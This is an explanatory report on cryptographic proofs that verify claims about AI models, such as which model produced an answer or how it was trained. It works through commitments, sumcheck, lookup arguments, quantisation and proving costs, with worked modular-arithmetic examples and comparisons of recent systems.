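# Cryptographic proofs of AI training and inference as public evidence

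## Claims about AI models and what it means to prove one

A cryptographic proof of AI training or inference is a file that a developer publishes with a claim about a model. Other people can check the file by computer without seeing the model. The technique comes from a branch of cryptography that dates from the 1980s. Two other ways to back such claims are repeating part of the computation and relying on reports signed with a key inside the chip that did the computation.

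A language model is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers, together with the numbers in those tables, called weights. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts one saved copy of the 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 at about 810 gigabytes. Inference is the use of a finished model. The program splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Training produces the weights. In each training step, the program runs the model on a batch of example texts, measures the error of its predictions, calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the error, and makes all the changes at once. The largest training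 runs take millions of steps.

### Four claims

An outsider who can only send questions to a finished service ordinarily has no way to check claims of these kinds:

1. This answer came from model M.
2. The developer trained M on data D by procedure P.
3. The training run used fewer than C arithmetic operations.
4. M scored S on a given test.

There are practical reasons to doubt the first claim. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined resellers that offer access to well-known models without disclosing where they send the requests. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, and tested 24 model offerings from three of them. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares the answers with the typical output of known models. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, what the resellers sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about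 37%, while the model bought directly from Google scored 83.82%. This evidence is statistical, and Zhang and colleagues stress that a fingerprint match supports a suspicion of substitution but does not prove it. They also note that an unstable service can lower a score.

The original provider has similar temptations. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proofs of inference, lists several: answering with a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights at lower precision than advertised (quantisation), cutting the text that the model reads, or shortening the reasoning that precedes an answer. A provider can also make such changes on only a small share of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a proposal for detecting substitution from the returned text alone, treats this as the hard case, because the provider saves money while most answers remain genuine. Honest providers also complicate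 the audit, because they may run M with settings that slightly change its answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) calls rerunning the model to check its answers infeasible for large models, and developers of closed models don't release the weights needed to do so.

The public has only the developer's description of a model's training data, and nothing to check it against. Microsoft AI (2026) states that it used no synthetic data from language models in the pre-training of MAI-Thinking-1, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. That claim is more definite than the account of Claude 4's data that Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* reproduces, which describes a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, third-party data and several other sources.

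The third claim has legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10<sup>25</sup> training operations for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out, enforcement depends on the figure the developer reports. Customers must also take a developer's test scores for a closed model at face value, as South, Camuto and colleagues observe in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). A customer with enough money could repeat the tests through the public service, but would have to settle the first claim to know which model had produced the answers.

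### Statements, witnesses and commitments

The prover makes a claim and produces evidence for it. The verifier, in practice a person's program, checks the evidence. The statement is a version of the claim exact enough for a computer to test. Most statements of interest are true because of some secret, which cryptographers call the witness. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of an RSA key, a large number N used for digital signatures. The statement is that N is a valid key, and the witness is the pair of secret prime numbers whose product is N. Anyone who saw the primes could easily confirm the statement, but could also forge signatures.

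*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) expresses the first of the four claims as f<sub>θ</sub>(x) − y = 0, where f<sub>θ</sub> is the model's computation with weights θ. The question x and the answer y are public, and the weights are the witness. The equation alone shows very little, because almost any answer has some set of weights that would produce it. The provider therefore has to tie θ to one particular model.

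A commitment is a short fingerprint, published in advance, that fixes a set of weights or data without revealing it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) names two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, which means it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, which means the publisher cannot later present different data under the same fingerprint. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing a single character of the file produces an entirely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. A hash alone binds well, but it hides the data only if others cannot guess it. Someone who suspects that the data is a certain public collection of texts can hash that collection and compare the results.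 To prevent this, developers mix a secret random number into the data before hashing.

The standard construction for large collections is the Merkle tree. Suppose a developer has four documents, A, B, C and D. The developer hashes each one to get a, b, c and d, then hashes a and b together to get e, and c and d together to get f. Hashing e and f together gives the root, which the developer publishes. To show later that document C was in the collection, the developer hands over C, d and e. The verifier hashes C to get c, hashes c and d together to get f, hashes e and f together, and checks that the result matches the published root. The verifier sees document C and two hashes, but not the text of the other three documents. The number of hashes needed grows slowly with the size of the collection, and for a million documents the developer would hand over 20.

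Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that a developer publish one such fingerprint before training begins:

h = H( H(architecture) ‖ MerkleRoot(dataset) ‖ MerkleRoot(w<sub>0</sub>) )

H is the hash function, ‖ denotes concatenation, and w<sub>0</sub> is the set of initial weights. The commitment prevents the developer from changing its claim later. It is no evidence that the claim is true, because a developer can commit to one dataset and train on another, so a proof has to connect the commitment to the computation.

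That proof must also show that the prover has the witness, not merely that a witness exists. Balan and colleagues illustrate the difference with SHA-256, a common hash function with 256-bit outputs. There are twice as many 257-bit inputs as outputs, so at least two inputs must share a hash, and anyone can prove this without being able to name such a pair. Similarly, a model's fingerprint is far shorter than its weights, so other sets of numbers with M's fingerprint exist in principle, and proving only that fitting weights exist would establish nothing about M. In a proof of knowledge, the prover shows that it has weights that fit. Since nobody can find a second set with M's fingerprint, these are the weights of M.

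### Soundness and zero knowledge

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. The survey *Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* sets out three requirements for them. Completeness means an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, whatever the prover does. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing from the exchange except that the statement is true.

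In a well-known example, someone has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that they differ. The friend takes the balls behind their back, chooses whether to switch them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the balls were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is below one in a million, so after 20 correct answers the friend has strong evidence that the balls differ, but still does not know which one is red.

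This is an interactive proof, in which the verifier poses random challenges and the prover responds. It persuades only the person who chose the challenges. A video of the session would not convince a third party, because the prover and verifier could have agreed on the switches beforehand. For public claims, cryptographers use non-interactive proofs, which consist of a single message. The prover obtains each challenge by hashing the earlier parts of that message, so it cannot pick convenient challenges, and anyone can recompute them later.

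However, the prover can make many attempts in private and publish only one that passes, so designers have to allow for this. In Song's system, the challenges select random samples of the computation. A provider that falsified half of the work would have a 2<sup>−105</sup> chance of passing 105 samples. Even after 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, its chance of success would be about 2<sup>−41</sup>, or one in two trillion.

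Most systems in practical use are technically arguments rather than proofs, because a cheating prover with unlimited computing power could deceive the verifier, though one with realistic resources could not. The A in SNARK, short for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge", reflects this. A zkSNARK is also zero-knowledge. "Succinct" means that the proof is short and takes much less work to check than the computation it covers. Many systems for neural networks achieve this with the sumcheck protocol, which reduces one enormous sum to a few random tests. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system called zkLLM that needs up to 15 minutes on one data-centre chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The resulting proof is smaller than 200 kilobytes. Checking proofs of this general kind takes between milliseconds and seconds.

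All these guarantees apply only to the formal statement, which can differ a good deal from its description in ordinary language. Song's statement is, roughly, that the provider holds a record of a computation that fits the committed model and produced this response, and that the shares of faulty computation and of improperly chosen tokens are below two published thresholds. Both thresholds are one half by default, so a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still produce valid proofs. Song defends this setting on the ground that the common frauds affect much more than half of a response. For example, a provider that sends a whole request to a cheaper model falsifies the entire response. Thresholds of one tenth would make proving take about 6.6 times as much computation. The choice is reasonable, but a customer who reads "proved to come from model M" would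 not guess that the proof tolerates this much substitution.

### Who can run the check

A proof is publicly verifiable if anyone, not only a chosen auditor, can check it. Many kinds of evidence lack this property. Checking a designated-verifier proof requires a secret key. *Succinct Publicly-Certifiable Proofs* describes a middle option, in which a committee that shares a secret first certifies the proof and everyone else can then rely on the certificate. Other schemes have physical or legal limits on who can check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recounts a proposal for arms-control-style inspections of training runs, in which the prover and verifier run the checks on a neutral computing cluster that both trust. This could satisfy two governments that each send inspectors, but the public would have only the inspectors' report.

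### Three routes to evidence

The first route is mathematical proof, in which the developer turns the computation into a formal statement and publishes a zero-knowledge proof of it. The second is repetition, in which someone reruns part of the training or inference and compares the results. The third is remote attestation, in which a chip uses its built-in key to sign a report of the software it is running. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that a client compares this report with published fingerprints of the code. A receipt signed by the provider is not one of these routes because it is, in Song's words, "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

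| Route | What the checker must trust | Cost to the prover | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | The assumptions of the cryptography, the checking program, and the match between the formal statement and the claim | High. For inference, 71–93 times the time needed to process the prompt in FlashProve, a recent prototype (Song); for one fine-tuning step, about 1,000 times the step itself (Xia and colleagues) | Anyone with the commitment, the statement and the proof |
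| Repeating the work | Whoever repeats it, and the assumption that small numerical differences leave no room for cheating | Low. Saved records, plus settings that make a run exactly repeatable, which slowed one 7-billion-weight model by 1.6–8.2% (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues); the checker pays for the repetition | Usually only those who receive the weights, the inputs and the random seeds |
| Signed hardware reports | The chip's maker, its keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to tampering | Low (Peng and colleagues) | Anyone can check the signature; only those who can read the software learn what it vouches for |

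The methods that take less computation than mathematical proof require more trust, and whether that matters depends on the opponent. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting that the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted in May, warns that attested hardware typically offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. A company worried about a careless supplier may accept that risk, but a state relying on chips inside a rival's data centre probably would not. The public cannot check closed models by repeating the computation, because their owners will not release the weights. Researchers pursue mathematical proof despite the extra computation because it is the only one of the three methods that lets anyone check a claim without seeing the weights or relying on a chip maker.

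"Anyone", in the first row of the table, means anyone who can run a program and read the result. Very few of those people could follow the mathematics behind the result, search the program for errors, or compare the formal statement with the sentence on the provider's website. Suppose someone who can't do these things believes that model M wrote an answer because the program accepted the proof. That belief may rest on the proof, but it may also rest on the word of the experts who vouch for the proof. If it rests on the experts' word, it is an open question how much more reason the person has to believe it than someone who took the developer's word.

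## How a neural network's arithmetic becomes a short proof

Most proof systems for language models use the same steps to turn billions of multiplications into a proof that an ordinary computer can check. The prover rounds the model's numbers to integers and writes each layer as a set of equations. It then reduces the equations to claims about a few numbers and proves that these claims are consistent with the commitment to the weights. A hash function replaces the verifier's random questions, so the prover can send the whole proof in one message.

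### Rounding the model to integers

Language models normally calculate in floating point, a format that stores each number as a few significant digits and an exponent. Proof systems work with integers and have only addition and multiplication as basic operations. A prover can build a floating-point multiplication out of these, but it needs many extra equations for the exponent and the rounding. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) compared proving times for Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights in 48 layers. For a single token, proving only the large multiplications by weights in one layer would take about 34 hours in floating point, while the same task took 95 seconds in 16-bit integers. They extrapolated the floating-point figure from eight columns of each table of weights, but integers would still be more than 100 times faster if that estimate were ten times too high.

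Quantisation closes that gap. In the simplest method, the developer chooses a scale s for each table of numbers X:

s = max|X| / (2<sup>b−1</sup> − 1)

Here b is the number of bits and s is the scale. Each number x becomes the integer nearest to x/s. If the largest weight in a table is 2.54 and b is 8, then s is 2.54/127 = 0.02, and a weight of 0.731 becomes 37, which stands for 0.74. The developer usually sets the scales in advance from sample texts, because a proof takes much more computation when the scales depend on the input.

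Rounding a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from a particular text, does more damage than rounding its weights. Yoon and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. With 8-bit weights, perplexity stayed below about 1.2 times its original level. With 8-bit activations, it rose more than tenfold for most of the nine models, and most needed at least 12 or 14 bits. On three versions of GPT-2, a small older model, the extra bits hardly affected proving time, since the prover handles the same number of operations either way.

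### Equations in a finite field

The integers are elements of a finite field, which in the simplest case consists of the numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Any result outside that range is replaced by its remainder after division by p. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 50 = 9, and −15 is the same as 86 because 86 + 15 = 101. Dividing by 8 means multiplying by 38, because 8 × 38 = 304 = 3 × 101 + 1, which leaves a remainder of 1. Practical systems use primes of between 31 and about 255 bits.

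A quantised model uses division with rounding to scale a large product back down. Field division does not round, so the prover supplies a quotient and a remainder instead. To divide 1,234 by 16, it supplies 77 and 2, and the verifier's equation is 1,234 = 16 × 77 + 2. But 76 and 18 would also satisfy the equation, so the statement must include a range check that the remainder lies between 0 and 15.

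Wrapping also means that a prover could pass off one total as another, such as 55 as 156, because the two are equal modulo 101. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover that uses a 31-bit prime, p. A sum of 2<sup>15</sup> products of 8-bit integers can reach 2<sup>29</sup>, close to the limit of about 2<sup>31</sup>, so Solberg adds bounds to every equation to keep both sides below p. Almost any intermediate value fits under a 255-bit prime, but each multiplication takes longer.

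### Sumcheck

Nearly all of a language model's arithmetic consists of sums of products. For example, with four weights (3, 5, 4, 7) and four activations (4, 1, 6, 2), the sum is 3×4 + 5×1 + 4×6 + 7×2 = 55. A verifier could redo this sum by hand, but a sum in a real model has thousands of terms or more, and the verifier may not have access to the weights. The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, lets the verifier check the total with a few random questions. The example below runs the protocol modulo 101.

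The prover first arranges both lists in a grid, with t for the row and s for the column:

| | Weight, s = 0 | Weight, s = 1 | Activation, s = 0 | Activation, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| t = 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

It then extends each column beyond the grid along a straight line. The first column of weights goes from 3 to 4, so its formula is 3 + t. The formulas for the other columns are 5 + 2t, 4 + 2t and 1 + t. At t = 10 the weights are 13 and 25, although the model contains no such row. Cryptographers call this the multilinear extension of the table, and it lets the verifier query many more points than the table has entries.

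**Round 1.** The prover claims a total of 55 and sends the sum of the products in row t, as a polynomial:

g<sub>1</sub>(t) = (3 + t)(4 + 2t) + (5 + 2t)(1 + t) = 17 + 17t + 4t²

The verifier computes g<sub>1</sub>(0) = 17 and g<sub>1</sub>(1) = 38 and checks that they add to 55. It then draws a random challenge, say 10, and computes g<sub>1</sub>(10) = 587, which is 82 modulo 101. The prover must now show that the products in row 10 add to 82.

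**Round 2.** In row 10 the weights are 13 and 25 and the activations are 24 and 11. The prover extends these along the columns and sends the product:

g<sub>2</sub>(s) = (13 + 12s)(24 − 13s) = 9 + 18s + 46s² (modulo 101)

The verifier checks that g<sub>2</sub>(0) + g<sub>2</sub>(1) = 9 + 73 = 82. It draws another challenge, say 3, and computes g<sub>2</sub>(3) = 477, which is 73 modulo 101.

In the final check, t = 10 and s = 3, so the extended weight is 13 + 36 = 49 and the extended activation is 24 − 39 = −15, which is 86 modulo 101. Their product is 49 × 86 = 4,214, which is 73 modulo 101, and the verifier accepts.

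The verifier needed one number from the extended weights and one from the extended activations. Each additional round doubles the number of terms the protocol can handle, so 30 rounds can handle a sum of about a billion terms.

Now suppose the prover falsely claims 56. It has to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add to 56, so it cannot send g<sub>1</sub>. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points. The prover's best option is to choose a polynomial that agrees with g<sub>1</sub> at two points, such as 43 + 29t + 42t², which passes the first check and matches g<sub>1</sub> at t = 2 and t = 3. If the verifier draws 2 or 3 as its challenge, the prover's next claim is true and it can finish honestly. After any other challenge, the prover has to defend another false claim. If the challenge is 10, for instance, it must claim 89 when the true value is 82. In round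 2, at most two challenges can make the prover's claim true. If the verifier draws neither, the final product will not match the claim. The prover's chance of success is therefore at most 2/101 + 2/101 = 4/101, or about 4%.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system that proves how well a committed model predicts given texts, states the general bound as degree times rounds divided by the size of the field. With degree 2, 30 rounds and a field of about 2<sup>128</sup> elements, the bound is 60/2<sup>128</sup>, or roughly 2<sup>−122</sup>. Model size affects the bound only through the number of rounds, so a much larger model weakens the guarantee very little. Sable keeps the model's values in a 31-bit field for speed, but that field is too small for such a bound, so it draws the sumcheck challenges from a larger field of about 2<sup>124</sup> elements built on top of it.

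Running a separate sumcheck for every entry of a large output table would be wasteful. Instead the verifier picks a random point (u, v) in the extension of the whole output Y = XW, and the prover runs a single sumcheck on

Y(u, v) = Σ<sub>b</sub> X(u, b) W(b, v)

If any entry of Y were wrong, Y's extension would almost certainly have the wrong value at a random point, so one check covers the entire product.

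### Table lookups for everything else

Between matrix multiplications, a model applies functions that are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. GELU applies a smooth curve to each activation, softmax turns scores into proportions that add up to 1, and normalisation rescales a row of activations to a standard size. Like most proof systems for neural networks, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses different techniques for these functions and for the matrix products. The usual technique for the functions is a lookup argument. A public table lists every permitted input with its output, and the prover shows that each pair it used appears in the table.

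GELU turns 1.0 into about 0.84 and 2.0 into about 1.95. Measured in tenths, these are the pairs (10, 8) and (20, 20). The verifier draws a random number r and merges each pair into one value, input + r × output. With r = 7, the pairs become 66 and 59 modulo 101. Suppose the model used the pair (10, 8) twice and (20, 20) once. The prover commits to these counts, and the verifier draws a random β to test whether

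1/(β+66) + 1/(β+66) + 1/(β+59) = 2/(β+66) + 1/(β+59)

The left side has one term for each use, and the right side has one for each table row, multiplied by its count. A prover who used the false pair (10, 9), which merges to 73, would have 1/(β+73) on the left and nothing to match it on the right. The two sides would agree for only a few values of β. Both sides are long sums, so the prover can use sumcheck again to prove them.

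A prover could escape detection by using the false pair exactly 101 times, because this would add 101/(β+73) to the left side, which is 0 modulo 101. Solberg prevents this by splitting the lookups into batches smaller than p. The batches are needed because running 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-weight model, takes about 700 billion lookups, and the p used there is only about 2 billion.

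Softmax needs exponentials over a wide range, so a single lookup table for them would be enormous. Liang and colleagues instead split each input into digits, look up each digit in its own small table and multiply the results. With decimal digits, for example, e<sup>−347</sup> = e<sup>−300</sup> × e<sup>−40</sup> × e<sup>−7</sup>, so three tables of ten entries would replace one of a thousand. Softmax still takes 56–64% of their proving time on models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, because the model computes a score for every pair of tokens.

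A table that is too coarse can ruin the model. At one normalisation step in Qwen2.5-7B, Yoon and colleagues found inputs between 0 and about 65,461. A table of 65,536 evenly spaced entries covers that range in steps of about 1, which rounded 66% of the inputs to zero and raised perplexity about 1,500-fold. With 2<sup>24</sup> entries, perplexity returned almost exactly to its earlier level. But when Yoon and colleagues enlarged the GELU and softmax tables of the smallest GPT-2 from 2<sup>16</sup> to 2<sup>24</sup> entries, proving took 2.6 times as long. Shrinking the tables to 2<sup>8</sup> entries instead did not save any time.

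The verifier has to build each table itself or check it independently. A prover who could choose the table could also choose the function.

### Tying the layers to the committed weights

The sumcheck example ended with two numbers that the verifier could not confirm, the weight 49 and the activation 86. The activations are the previous layer's output, so the claim that they extend to 86 at the point (10, 3) is a claim about that output, and the prover justifies it with another sumcheck. The prover works backwards like this from the model's answer to the user's text, and each layer's sumcheck leaves a claim about that layer's weights still to be confirmed. The last claim about activations concerns the user's text, which the verifier has. Peng and colleagues say that so many systems for neural networks rely on sumcheck because it fits layered computations. The verifier must also confirm that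 the claim passed back from each layer is the one proved for the preceding layer, because otherwise the proofs would be unrelated to each other.

The claims about weights remain. The number 49 is a combination of all four:

18 × 3 − 27 × 5 − 20 × 4 + 30 × 7 = 49

The Merkle tree described earlier would let the prover reveal the four weights one at a time, but the prover wants to keep them secret. A polynomial commitment fixes the whole table and later lets the prover open it at one point by proving the extended table's value there.

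Elliptic-curve commitments use points on a curve. Anyone can add two points or multiply a point by an integer, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the integer from the result on an ordinary computer. This is the discrete logarithm problem. Given two public points G and H, the prover in the example publishes one commitment for each row of weights:

C<sub>1</sub> = 3G + 5H and C<sub>2</sub> = 4G + 7H

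The verifier can compute −9C<sub>1</sub> + 10C<sub>2</sub> = 13G + 25H, a commitment to the row 10 weights 13 and 25, without knowing any of the weights. The prover then uses a short additional argument to show that this hidden row has the value 49 at s = 3. To switch to other weights with the same commitments, the prover would have to find a numerical relation between G and H, which means solving the discrete logarithm problem. Liang and colleagues use this layout and add a random multiple of another point to every row so that nobody can confirm a guess about the weights.

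Hash-based commitments start by encoding the table with an error-correcting code. The code Sable uses doubles the table's length and makes the encodings of any two different tables differ in more than half of their positions. The prover builds a Merkle tree over the encoding and publishes the root. The verifier then checks random positions and would soon find a mismatch if the prover had tampered with the encoding.

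Without further protection, an opening leaks information about the weights, because it is an equation in them. Four openings at well-chosen points would be enough to solve for the four weights above. Systems that protect closed models mask the openings and the sumcheck polynomials with random numbers. Sable, which is meant for models whose weights are already public, does not. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

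### Removing the verifier's questions

The challenges 10 and 3 protected the verifier only because the prover could not predict them. The Fiat–Shamir transformation is the standard way to derive such challenges by hashing, without a live verifier. In the example, the prover hashes the statement, the commitments and its first polynomial, and reduces the result modulo 101 to get the first challenge. It then hashes the same data and the second polynomial to get the second challenge. If the prover changed a polynomial to suit a challenge, the hash input would change, and so would the challenge.

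Since a prover can retry in private, the toy field would be useless for a published proof. With a 4/101 chance of success per attempt, a cheating prover would need about 25 attempts, which take a computer a tiny fraction of a second. With a chance of 2<sup>−122</sup>, it would need about 2<sup>122</sup> attempts, far more than any computer could make.

The usual security argument treats the hash function's outputs as truly random, an idealisation called the random-oracle model. On that basis, Solberg puts Sable's error at 2<sup>−103</sup> per round. This figure takes into account the billion or so extra hashes that the prover must do for each attempt at one stage of the proof. The argument also assumes that the program hashes everything it should. If the program leaves out part of the statement, the prover may be able to choose that part after seeing the challenge.

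### Why proving costs so much more than computing

In practice, proving a computation takes far longer than running it, even though the sumcheck prover's work grows only in proportion to the length of the sum. Xia and colleagues timed six provers and found that zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long to prove one layer of a 7-billion-weight model as the same chip took to run it. For a step of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model, VeriLoRA took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long, well above the factor of about 1,000 reported in the VeriLoRA paper.

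Xia and colleagues give four causes. AI chips are fast because they multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers in huge batches. An elliptic-curve system multiplies numbers of about 256 bits, and a chip has to break each of these multiplications into many small ones. Until very recently, provers did not use the chips' fastest units, the tensor cores.

The prover must also account for every intermediate value, most of which an ordinary run quickly discards. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-weight model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, roughly 200 times the size of the weights. It can run on an 80-gigabyte chip only because it processes one layer at a time.

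The prover then has to commit to these values, by encoding and hashing them or by multiplying them into curve points. A single table of 2<sup>28</sup> numbers, about 1.1 gigabytes, took 463 seconds to commit and prove on a powerful server processor.

The last cause is the chip's limited memory. Xia and colleagues found that moving data in and out took at most 8% of the proving time, but too little memory can prevent a proof altogether. Proving a fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-weight model required more than 40 gigabytes, so it could not run on the 40-gigabyte version of a chip, but it finished in 327 seconds on the 80-gigabyte version. For a model with only 270 million weights, DeepProve needed 60 gigabytes of the host computer's memory for 64 tokens and 260 gigabytes for 1,024.

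The most expensive step differs from one system to the next, as the measurements show:

| Prover and task | Largest item | Share of proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, one layer, 1,024 tokens | Opening commitments | 35.9% |
| zkLLM, one layer, 2,048 tokens | Recomputing the model's values in the field | 44.0% |
| VeriLoRA, fine-tuning step, 64 tokens | Opening commitments | 46.7% |
| Expander, one layer | Sumcheck | 80–85% |
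| ZKTorch, part of a layer | Making commitments | 56.3% |

This makes it hard to reduce proving time by speeding up any single operation. Xia and colleagues cite a design called Chimera that made sumcheck almost 8 times faster but whole proofs only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. Sharing work across tokens is more promising. In VeriLoRA, opening the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048, while the time to open the intermediate values rose from 6 to 55 seconds. Designing the integer model, the field and the chip together also works better. Solberg reports that proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model.

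### Choosing a commitment

The choice of commitment scheme affects efficiency, and also whom the public has to trust and for how long. KZG, a widely used elliptic-curve scheme, needs a trusted setup, in which somebody generates the public parameters from a secret number and must then destroy it, because anyone who kept the number could forge openings. Developers reduce this risk by having many people contribute to the secret, so that one honest participant is enough to keep the setup secure, but the public still has to trust that at least one was honest. Hyrax, the elliptic-curve scheme whose layout Liang and colleagues adopt, has no such secret, and neither do hash-based schemes.

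Xia and colleagues ran the same transformer layer through one prover with three different commitments:

| | KZG (elliptic curve) | Hyrax (elliptic curve) | Orion (hash-based) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted setup | Yes | No | No |
| Proof size | 0.90 MB | 0.96 MB | 6.56 MB |
| Proving time | 14.2 s | 13.5 s | 9.3 s |
| Checking time | 6.1 s | 5.8 s | 2.4 s |
| Soundness against quantum computers | No | No | Plausible |

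The hash-based version also used a smaller field, so the differences in speed don't come from the commitment alone. The difference in size is typical. A hash-based proof contains many sampled positions, each with its path through a Merkle tree, and for full models these make the proof large. Sable's proofs take between 106 and 477 mebibytes, which is more practical for an auditor than for someone using a phone. The standard remedy is recursion, in which the prover runs the verifier's program on the large proof and publishes a small proof that the program accepted it. Solberg has built only part of this for Sable.

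A large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem, and its owner could then open an elliptic-curve commitment to any weights that suited the claim. Hash functions have no comparable known weakness. Once such machines exist, a published elliptic-curve proof will remain good evidence only if people can establish that it was made before them. The commitments of Liang and colleagues would still keep the weights secret, because the random multiple in each row hides them even from an attacker with unlimited computing power.

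### The model proved and the model served

The proofs described above are about an integer model, but most providers serve a floating-point one, and the two usually but not always have the same most probable next token. Solberg found that Sable's integer model and the 16-bit original had the same one at 86.3% of positions in a collection of Wikipedia articles. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that also replaces the model with an integer version. According to Solberg, that version's most probable token differs from the original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

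These rates compare single predictions after identical text. In a real answer, one different token changes the text that all later predictions depend on. If disagreements were independent, two ten-token passages would be identical less than a quarter of the time at a match rate of 86.3%. The integer model therefore often words its answers differently from the original, but their quality suffers much less. Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a test of general knowledge and one of school mathematics.

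The floating-point model's output can also vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services return varying answers even when the user sets them to always choose the most probable token. One reason is that rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 1,000 when added from left to right, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but 1,001 when the two small numbers are added first. The order can change with the software and with the number of other requests the chip is handling. "The output of model M on this question" may therefore not identify a single text without further details of the run.

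A provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model, as Solberg recommends. The proof then covers the computation that produced the answer, but the customer gets a slightly different model from the one in the developer's published tests. The alternative is to serve the floating-point model and accept answers close enough to the integer model's predictions, which gives a dishonest provider some room to deviate.

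Serving the integer model leaves open where its weights came from. Sable's statement covers only the committed integers, not the floating-point model. If the original weights are public, anyone can run Solberg's conversion program on them and compare the resulting fingerprint with the commitment. If the original weights are secret, outsiders have only the developer's word that the integers are a rounded copy of M.

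## Proving which model produced an answer

A provider can save money by answering with a cheaper model. Song notes that it can also skip some of the model's layers or send a stored answer to a similar earlier question. Statistical tests of the answers can detect a wholesale swap, but Song adds that one such test fails when a provider swaps the model on 20% of requests or fewer. Proofs of individual answers avoid this weakness because the provider cannot produce a proof for an answer that the committed model would not have given. The main obstacle has been the time proofs take, which fell between 2024 and late 2026 from about an hour for one of the smallest language models to about a minute for a model with 400 billion weights.

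### From GPT-2 to 400 billion weights

ZKML, a system from 2024, translates a neural network into equations for Halo2, a general-purpose proof system. According to Song, ZKML took 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors to prove a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights. zkLLM, also from 2024, uses lookup tables that a graphics chip (GPU) can process in parallel and a special protocol for attention, the step in which the model scores pairs of tokens. On one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a pass of a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model over 2,048 tokens, less than a quarter of ZKML's time for a model with 160 times as many weights. Xia and colleagues describe zkLLM as interactive, so a provider would have to add the Fiat–Shamir step before publishing its proofs.

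In 2025, Qu and colleagues' zkGPT reduced the proving time for GPT-2 to 21.8 seconds on an ordinary server processor. Neither zkGPT nor zkLLM could yet check a customer's whole answer. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token, and zkLLM as focused on particular components such as softmax.

DeepProve proves a whole answer with a single pass through the model, instead of proving the separate pass that produced each token. When a model processes a text, it calculates scores for the next token at every position, using only the tokens up to that point. The prover can therefore run the prompt and the finished answer through the model once and show that each token of the answer is the one the model would have produced there. For a 100-token prompt and a 100-token answer, this pass covers 199 tokens. The separate passes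 would cover 100, 101 and so on up to 199 tokens, or 14,950 in total, which is about 75 times as many.

Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve proves 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a Gemma 3 model with 270 million weights. The rate rises to 1,855 tokens per minute when several machines share the work. Like DeepProve, zkAgent proves whole sequences, and its published results are for GPT-2. Xia and colleagues could not get DeepProve to run a 7-billion-weight model in any configuration they tried.

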